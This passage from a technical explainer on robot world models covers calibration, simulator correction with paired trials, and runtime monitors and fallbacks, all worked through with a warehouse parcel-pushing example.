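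The fall from 12.9 to 7.1 points is the difference between two models, so it can't be attributed to a single correction. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from the simulator that ran the test, which may account for part of its lead. In another experiment, which did show the effect of the correction, Li and colleagues altered recorded actions, for instance so that a gripper would miss, and trained DreamTrue further with a second network that penalises visible defects. In 160 cases with altered actions, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent. Nobody had carried out the altered actions, though, so a video without visible defects could still show the wrong outcome.

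The reference in the 240 episodes was a simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. As with the predicted crystals, the result bounds only the disagreement between the model and the simulator. It does not include the simulator's own errors with slipping and half-grasped objects, which are additional.

### Correlation and calibration

Correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever the line's intercept or upward slope, so it doesn't detect a constant error. If three policies succeed in 30, 50 and 70 percent of real trials and the model predicts 10, 30 and 50 percent, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every prediction is 20 points too low. The Veo model's low success rates and RoboWorld's generous judge are errors of this kind. Neither matters to a developer choosing which version of a policy to keep. But a ranking without a rate is no use for the warehouse, because its specification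 allows a parcel in the walkway in at most one plan in a thousand.

*Calibration* here means that predicted rates match real ones. HF-WM's average error of 2.41 points is evidence of calibration. It rules out a large constant bias for those six policies, which the correlation of 0.983 alone would not do.

It would be convenient if each model had one fixed bias, which a tester could measure once and subtract. The DreamTrue experiment suggests otherwise. For Ctrl-World, the fitted line was

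predicted rate = 0.919 × real rate + 8.7 points.

A policy with a real success rate of 10 percent would appear to succeed 18 percent of the time, while one with a real rate of 90 percent would appear to succeed 91 percent of the time. The weakest policies gain the most because they have the most failures for the model to turn into successes. The direction of the bias also differs between models, with Veo's success rates too low and Ctrl-World's too high.

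### Policies unlike those tested

A correlation also depends on how different the tested policies are from one another. Suppose a model's predicted rates scatter around the real ones with a standard deviation of τ, and the real rates of the policies have a standard deviation of σ. Then

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

When τ is 5 points, the correlation r is 0.97 for policies that differ by 20 points but 0.71 for policies that differ by only 5. A high correlation across a mixed group therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably choose between two nearly equal policies. The Veo study had this problem with unfamiliar objects, where all the policies did badly and the model had trouble telling them apart.

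RoboWorld offers the best evidence that rankings carry over to new policies. Its world model was trained on DROID recordings, not on runs of the eight policies, so all eight were new to it. But they all control the same type of robot. The eight policies in the Veo study were even more similar, since they were versions of one model.

The conformal argument also gives a rough guarantee when applied to policies instead of pushes. If a seventh policy were exchangeable with the six that Tu and colleagues tested, its error would be no larger than the largest of the six errors with probability at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. A tester would need 19 policies to reach 95 percent. No number of tested policies is enough if the new policy comes from a different population, for example because it moves faster than the others or uses another kind of gripper.

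World models can also be less accurate on failed runs than on successful ones. Tu and colleagues compared generated video with real video for 100 successful and 100 failed runs. For Cosmos 3, a standard measure of visual difference was 50 percent higher on the failed runs. HF-WM had much lower values on both groups, but its value was also about 50 percent higher on the failed runs. A world model validated on good policies can therefore be less accurate for a bad one. A policy trained inside the world model is an even harder case, because training, like planning, favours actions that the model overrates.

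### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If the bias changes from one policy to the next, the safest course is to measure it for each policy. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. The tester runs the policy in n environments both on the real robot and in simulation, and in N further environments in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the simplest form of the estimate is

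μ̂ = (mean of f over the N simulated runs) + (mean of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how far the simulator is off and corrects for it. (SureSim's main version averages f over all n + N environments, which uses the data more efficiently.)

Suppose the warehouse policy succeeds in 80 percent of 2,000 simulated picks. The engineers also stage 100 picks of the same kind with the real robot and simulate each of them. The policy succeeds in 81 of these picks in simulation and 71 in reality, so the simulation is 10 points too high, and the estimated real success rate is 80 − 10 = 70 percent. This is slightly lower than the 71 percent from the real trials because the 100 picks were a little easier than average, as their higher success rate in simulation indicates.

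On average, the estimate equals the true success rate, however inaccurate the simulator is. The expected value of the first term is the simulator's mean score, and that of the second is the real mean minus the simulator's mean, so the simulator's mean cancels when the two are added. To get an interval that is valid for a finite number of trials, Badithela and colleagues use a method that requires only that scores lie between known limits. The interval is still valid if the simulator is poor, but it is wider.

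How wide it gets depends on how consistently the simulator errs. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

compared with Var(Y)/n for real trials alone. In the warehouse example, many different simulators could be 10 points too high. The margins below use the ordinary normal approximation:

| Evidence from the 100 picks | Estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real trials only | 71% | ±9 points |
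| Simulator agrees with the robot on 88 picks | 70% | ±7 points |
| Simulator agrees on 64 picks, about as often as by chance | 70% | ±12 points |

With the first simulator, 100 paired picks are as informative as about 175 real picks alone, but with the second, the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulation.

### How much SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They turned a photograph of each object into a 3D model for a physics simulator, and drew up to 2,100 more objects from an existing library. They tested two policies, one that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general robot model trained further on seven objects. Each experiment used 60 paired trials, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit for a grasp.

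| Policy | Real mean | Simulated mean, same objects | Correlation | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − f | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, the simulator's average was only five points off, closer than for the tomato policy in the first row, but the simulator was useless because its rare failures fell on different objects from the robot's. A small bias therefore doesn't show that simulation will help. Badithela and colleagues also offer a hedged version, which reserves a quarter of the permitted error probability for an interval from real trials alone, so that a bad simulator does less harm.

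This case matters for safety because a policy worth certifying seldom fails. If a parcel falls in one pick in a thousand, the variance of the real outcome is about 0.001. If the simulator wrongly shows a fall in one pick in a hundred, the difference between simulated and real outcomes has a variance of about 0.01, and the engineers would need about ten times as many real picks as without the simulator. To save any trials, the simulator would have to disagree with the robot in fewer than about one pick in a thousand. Prediction-powered inference therefore helps most with success rates in the middle of the range and least with rare accidents.

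For the interval to be valid, all the environments must also be independent draws from one distribution, the real trials must be chosen at random among them, and nobody may tune the simulator on the paired results. The experiments met the first condition only approximately, because the extra objects came from the library. In the second row, the mean simulated score was 0.82 for the robot's own objects but 0.77 for the library's. With these averages, the formula lowers the estimate from the real trials' 0.83 to about 0.78. The gap may be due to chance, or the library's objects may be harder. If they are harder, the rectifier cannot correct for it, because it compares simulation with reality only on the objects that the robot handled.

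SureSim has so far used a physics simulator, but its proof allows the simulated score to come from any fixed procedure. A video model and its judge could therefore replace the simulator, and the paired trials would correct the combined errors of both. Badithela and colleagues name this as a next step.

### What the interval certifies

The interval covers the average score of one policy over one distribution of environments. Its validity comes entirely from the real trials, and the world model only makes it narrower. The engineers don't need to know anything about the model's training data, but the interval doesn't certify the model itself.

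Suppose the engineers measured the correction of −10 points for a cautious policy and now have a faster one that succeeds in 85 percent of simulated picks. Subtracting 10 points gives 75 percent, which would make the new policy look better than the old one at 70 percent. But if fast pushes expose more of the model's errors, the right correction might be −25 points, and the true rate 60 percent. The engineers need new paired trials for this policy and for any later version of it.

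The success rate is an average, so it can also hide a dangerous group of cases, and half-empty parcels therefore need their own paired trials. Even an exact rate for each group can't show whether the current pick is about to fail, so a runtime monitor is needed to detect that.

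## Monitoring predictions during operation

Even a network with a very low tested error rate will be wrong about some pushes, and a runtime monitor is meant to catch these errors while the robot is working. An *outcome monitor* compares the prediction with what the camera recorded, after the push is over. A *pre-action monitor* estimates, before the push, whether the prediction is reliable enough to act on.

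ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, treats runtime monitoring as defence in depth, an extra layer of protection in addition to the proof. The monitor checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and alerts people to anomalies that may affect safety. For some automated systems, the thesis envisages a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate for their combined behaviour.

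Skalse, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI framework, proposed a simple outcome monitor in a forum comment about a chess-playing AI. The engineers verify the AI against a learned model of chess and keep comparing the model's predictions with the actual game. If a prediction contradicts what happens, they shut the AI down or switch it to a safe mode. One contradiction is enough in chess because the rules are deterministic. The parcel network is harder to monitor because the engineers already accept that it sometimes errs, and a monitor that stopped the robot at every error would stop it many times a day.

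### The two loops

In the warehouse, an outcome monitor would work as follows:

1. The program stores the network's prediction before each push.
2. The robot pushes, and a second later the camera records where the parcels are.
3. The program measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions and counts a miss if it exceeds the tolerance.
4. It adds the result to a running measure of evidence that the network has become less accurate.
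5. If the evidence passes a threshold, the program blocks further pushes and hands control to the fallback.

A pre-action monitor runs through a different loop:

1. The planner proposes a push, and the network predicts the result.
2. The monitor computes a score for how unreliable the prediction looks, using the image, the push and sometimes the network's internal activations.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the robot pushes.
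4. Otherwise the fallback takes over. It might leave the parcel where it is and call a person.

The outcome monitor uses observed results, so it can detect an error only after the push. The pre-action monitor can prevent the push, but it has to estimate whether the prediction will be wrong. If the cleaners switch to an invisible floor polish, nothing will trigger the pre-action monitor, but the outcome monitor will record parcels sliding too far.

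### Betting against the network

Suppose a held-out test put the network's miss rate at 5 percent, and the engineers want an alarm if it rises to 15 percent. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level, repeated after every prediction, would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. *Sequential testing by betting* avoids this problem.

The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each prediction. After a miss it multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and after a hit by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the miss rate is still 5 percent, the bet is fair, because the expected factor is

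0.05 × (0.15/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.

The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20. Nobody can expect to profit from a series of fair bets by choosing when to stop. If the stake had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected stake above the starting stake of 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the robot runs. This is Ville's inequality.

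If the miss rate rises to 15 percent, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.070

per prediction. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 43 predictions on average, or 11 seconds at four predictions per second. (The true average is a little higher, since the last miss usually carries the stake past 20.) In that time the network misses about six times.

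Smaller changes take much longer to detect. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the same bet needs about 307 predictions to set off the alarm. Below about 9 percent, the stake tends to shrink, so the alarm may never go off. The engineers can split the stake between a bet on 15 percent and a bet on 10 percent. This shortens the delay at 10 percent to at most about 179 predictions and adds at most about ten predictions to the delay at 15 percent.

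A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. At a miss rate of 5 percent, the logarithm of the stake falls by about 0.05 per prediction. If the network works normally for an hour and its miss rate then rises to 15 percent, the stake takes about 44 minutes to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this makes false alarms inevitable in the long run. Raising the threshold to 115,200, the number of predictions in an eight-hour shift, is enough to keep them to at most one per shift on average. Starting from a stake of 1, detecting a rise to 15 percent then takes about 166 predictions, or 41 seconds.

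The 5 percent limit on false alarms also requires the chance of a miss to be at most 5 percent at every prediction, given everything that has happened so far. If misses normally come in bursts, such as when a delivery of soft parcels arrives, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the daily average is still 5 percent.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An alarm tells the engineers that the prediction sets have become too small, but it doesn't enlarge them. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the sets after every outcome. Like split conformal prediction, it uses a quantile of recorded errors as the radius, but it keeps changing which quantile. The radius at step t covers a share 1 − α_t of the recorded errors, and the update is

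α_{t+1} = α_t + λ × (α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is a step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 5 percent and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 4.75 percentage points, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises α_t by 0.25 points.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, restate the guarantee. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

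(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT).

In the example, the bound is 20/T, or 0.14 percentage points after an hour (14,400 predictions). It does not assume exchangeability or anything else about how the data arise, so it holds even if the network deteriorates or the planner changes its behaviour.

The guarantee can be this general because it constrains only the average miss rate over time. The misses can still all fall on pushes at the shelf edge, as they can with split conformal prediction. The method can also become temporarily useless. Two misses in a row, starting from α_t = 5 percent, push α_t below zero, and the set then contains every possible outcome for about the next 18 predictions. A planner that must be safe for every outcome in the set could not push anything during that time.

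### Filters that decide before the robot acts

Many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. A *latent safety filter* uses such a model to check a proposed action. A learned function V estimates how close the robot will come to a failure from a given latent state, even if it acts as safely as it can from then on. If V is below a small threshold at the predicted next state, the filter replaces the action with one from a fallback policy.

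V and the fallback policy are trained on futures imagined by the world model, so they inherit its mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, gives an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the world model had to imagine the car entering it, it instead imagined the car jumping to a safe place.

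UNISafe adds a monitor that runs before each action. Several small networks are trained to predict the next latent state, and the monitor measures how much they disagree after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts in the outcome. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. V and the fallback policy therefore learn to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

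The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out recordings of familiar behaviour, so the guarantee limits how often the monitor flags a familiar situation, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold 0.3 above the calibrated value cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95 to 43 percent.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block has to stay on the stack. They compared the filters from 1,000 random starting conditions:

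| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without a monitor | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same filter, total spread of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The monitor prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter, but one attempt in five still failed. The last row shows how easily a monitor can reduce failures by preventing action. The method in that row had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but more than three times as many unfinished attempts.

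Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe again led to fewer failures than the ordinary filter. They state that UNISafe does not formally guarantee that failures won't occur, that the robot has to start in a familiar and safe state, and that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

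The warehouse engineers lack the parcel network's training data, but they could train the small networks on their own footage. Disagreement among the small networks would then indicate that a push is unlike the filmed ones, and so outside the range that the engineers' held-out test covers.

### Using observed errors to judge the next action

Cao and Bansal tested a case in which the small networks agree but are all wrong. They simulated a car that drives 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone, using a world model trained on 1,500 trajectories without such a zone. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they shared the same bias.

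Their own filter feeds the results of an outcome monitor into a pre-action check:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera image.
2. It adds this error to a list and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius.
3. It draws a ball of that radius around the next predicted state and searches the ball for the state with the lowest V.
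4. If even this worst state looks safe, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the measured error rose immediately, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. Few error measurements are available at the start of a run, so the filter begins with the ball's largest allowed radius and reduces it as evidence comes in.

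In the hardware experiment, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 120 recorded action sequences, half of which had originally failed, once under each of four filters. A third of the recordings were ordinary, a third included a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and for the last third the world model received camera images delayed by ten steps, about two thirds of a second. All the filters rescued a significant number of the ordinary failures. With the sudden jerk, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. With delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many as the new one.

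This is good evidence that observed errors reveal problems that disagreement misses. But each condition had only 20 failed recordings, and the recorded actions could not change in response to the filter. In a closed-loop simulation, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter once the researchers introduced time mismatches and delays. UNISafe also left many more attempts unfinished, because the arm often stalled.

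Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. For a ten-second run with the hardware settings, their theorem guarantees with 75 percent probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most about 56 percent of the steps. The theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter can violate this assumption by steering the robot into recoveries that were not in the calibration runs.

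### Which side is wrong?

When a prediction and a camera image disagree, the fault may lie with the camera. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, designed a monitor for that case. They worked mainly with DreamerV3, a world model that computes one probability distribution over the latent state before it receives the new image and another afterwards. *Surprise* is the divergence between the two,

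KL(distribution after the image ‖ distribution before the image),

and in their simulations it grew with the amount of noise they added to the sensors.

For an agent with several sensors, the method searches for the combination of sensors that causes the least surprise and ignores the rest. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to cope with missing sensors, then corrupted up to five of its sensors at once in a driving simulator, always leaving at least one intact. The agent kept much of its performance by ignoring the faulty sensors.

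An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to use when an image is corrupted. The monitor rejects an image if, even after an attempt to remove the noise, the model's reconstruction of it is worse than usual by more than five standard deviations. The agent then acts on the world model's own prediction until a usable image arrives. In a four-lane driving task, this method gave the best scores under every kind of noise tested. A similar procedure for Cosmos Predict 2.5, one of Nvidia's video models, raised the average quality score of videos generated from corrupted input from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures properties such as smoothness and consistency, so it is weak evidence about whether the predicted events were correct.

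In the warehouse, this fallback would be sensible if a flickering lamp dazzled the camera for half a second, but dangerous if a parcel moved in a way the network had not predicted. The monitor would then treat the camera as faulty, discard the only correct information, and continue with the wrong prediction. The version with several sensors has a related weakness, since it favors whichever sensors agree with the model. To tell a camera fault from a wrong prediction, the engineers need evidence that doesn't depend on the network, such as readings from a scale under the shelf.

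### Probes that limit missed failures

A threshold that limits only false alarms does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set limits on both kinds of error in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their probe is a small network that takes a robot policy's internal activations as input and outputs a failure score at every step. They trained it mainly on activations from the moments before each failure, because activations recorded afterwards show what a failed attempt looks like and are less useful for predicting one.

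The engineers choose the alarm threshold by testing many candidates on calibration episodes. A threshold qualifies only if, with 90 percent confidence, false alarms occur in at most a share α of successful episodes and the probe catches at least a share β of failures by the time they begin. If no threshold qualifies, the method abstains and gives no guarantee.

In 4 to 7 of 14 runs on a simulated benchmark, depending on the target, the method abstained by returning no threshold, even though the targets allowed false alarms in 15 to 50 percent of successful episodes. On new episodes of familiar tasks, the limits on false alarms and missed failures both held in every run where it returned one. On tasks absent from training and calibration, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of those runs and the missed-failure limit in 57 to 90 percent. Podolinsky and colleagues point out that the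 formal guarantee does not cover these tasks, because their episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. A common alternative always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm target in at most 21 percent of runs on unfamiliar tasks.

Abstaining is a real advantage, since the engineers learn before deployment that they have no adequate monitor. The two limits also give a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is genuine. If a share π of all episodes fail, the bound is

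πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In the benchmark, the lower bound on the share of alarms that are genuine was 58 to 71 percent, because failures were common. If only one warehouse plan in a thousand fails, and the monitor flags at most 10 percent of successful plans (α) and at least 80 percent of failing ones (β), the bound is 0.8 percent. There could then be about 125 false alarms for every genuine one, and people might soon start to ignore the alarms.

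In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) describe a monitor that outputs a calibrated probability that a camera-controlled vehicle will remain safe over the next several frames. They found this probability easier to predict over long horizons than a safe-or-unsafe label. With such a probability, the engineers could set the alarm to trigger at a lower predicted risk for a push above the walkway than for one at floor level.

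### The error has to be observable

An outcome monitor can only count errors that its sensors detect. Suppose a push leaves a parcel exactly where the network predicted, but the parcel's contents have slid towards the edge of the shelf. The camera shows no error, but the parcel tips over at the next vibration. A parcel that falls behind the shelf may also disappear from view without producing a measurable error.

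Cao and Bansal compute the error between two latent states that both come from the world model. If the model never learned to represent how full a parcel is, a half-empty parcel and a full one can have the same latent state, and the measured error stays small. The warehouse engineers should therefore measure positions with a separate tracking program.

Pre-action monitors have a similar limit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not represent. For example, if the model has no representation of a person stepping out from behind a shelf, recalibrating its confidence will not warn the robot.

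### The alarm has to come before the harm

A parcel that falls from a shelf two metres high reaches the floor in about 0.64 seconds. The network predicts positions one second ahead, so the parcel has already landed in the walkway when the outcome monitor compares the prediction with the result. The monitor can protect people from later pushes if the first misses are harmless. About six misses occur before the betting test detects a rise in the miss rate to 15 percent. If one miss in fifty puts a parcel in the walkway, the chance of this happening before the alarm is up to about 13 percent.

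The robot can make errors visible earlier by pushing slowly. If the network also predicts the first few millimetres of movement, the monitor can compare this prediction with the camera image and, if they differ, stop the push while the parcel is still well supported. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend that, if an important uncertainty remains before any irreversible action, the system should first gather more information or, where feasible, wait or switch to a backup strategy. Checking the early movement doesn't help when the first few millimetres look normal and the parcel tips suddenly at the end.

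ARIA's idea of alerting people to anomalies has the same limit. A supervisor who needs a minute to look at a warning can respond in time to gradual wear on the gripper, but not to a falling parcel.

### The fallback has to be safe from where the robot is

Stopping is a safe fallback when the arm is empty. If the arm is steadying a parcel that already hangs over the edge, it has to keep holding on, because withdrawing would let the parcel fall. Ma and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that carries a load across a slippery floor and may have to regain its balance before it can wait. They want the system to check that a backup is feasible before it accepts an action. In the warehouse, the planner would reject any push that passes through a position from which the arm could neither hold the parcel nor put it down safely.

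The fallback also has to work without the component that has just failed. In the filters of Seo and colleagues and of Cao and Bansal, the fallback policy was trained inside the same world model whose predictions the monitor flags as unreliable, and the single-camera agent of Zollicoffer and colleagues falls back on the world model's prediction. These fallbacks often helped in the experiments, but an error in the model can make both the planner and the fallback fail. If the warehouse fallback used the parcel network to find a safe place to put a parcel down, it could choose a spot from which the parcel slides into the walkway.

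Dalrymple and colleagues describe a better arrangement for self-driving cars, in which the backup system has its own world model with weaker assumptions and only has to meet a smaller, core safety specification. A similar backup in the warehouse could hold the arm still, sound a warning and wait until the walkway is empty. It would not need to predict how parcels slide. Its safety would depend on the strength of the gripper and the arm's brakes, which the engineers can test separately.

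### Adding a monitor to the guarantee

To get credit for the monitor in the verifier's calculation, the engineers need numbers for it:

P(harm from a component error) ≤ P(error without a timely alarm) + P(alarm and the fallback fails).

Suppose 1 percent of plans contain a dangerous network error and the monitor catches 90 percent of these in time. The first term is then 0.1 percent, which is the whole allowance in the warehouse specification. If alarms occur in 5 percent of plans, most of them false, and the fallback fails 1 percent of the time, the second term adds 0.05 percent. A monitor that raises many false alarms can therefore make the robot less safe if the fallback is unreliable.

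Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, and each fails at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. A monitor that uses the same camera and latent states as the network is unlikely to fail independently of it, because an unfamiliar parcel that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too.

The engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor misses the network's errors. By the zero-failure rule, they need 299 errors, all caught in time, to show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 percent of them. If the network errs on one push in a hundred, collecting 299 errors takes about 29,900 pushes. They can collect errors faster by provoking them, for instance by hiding weights in the parcels or changing the polish on the shelves, but the measured miss rate then applies only to errors like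 those.
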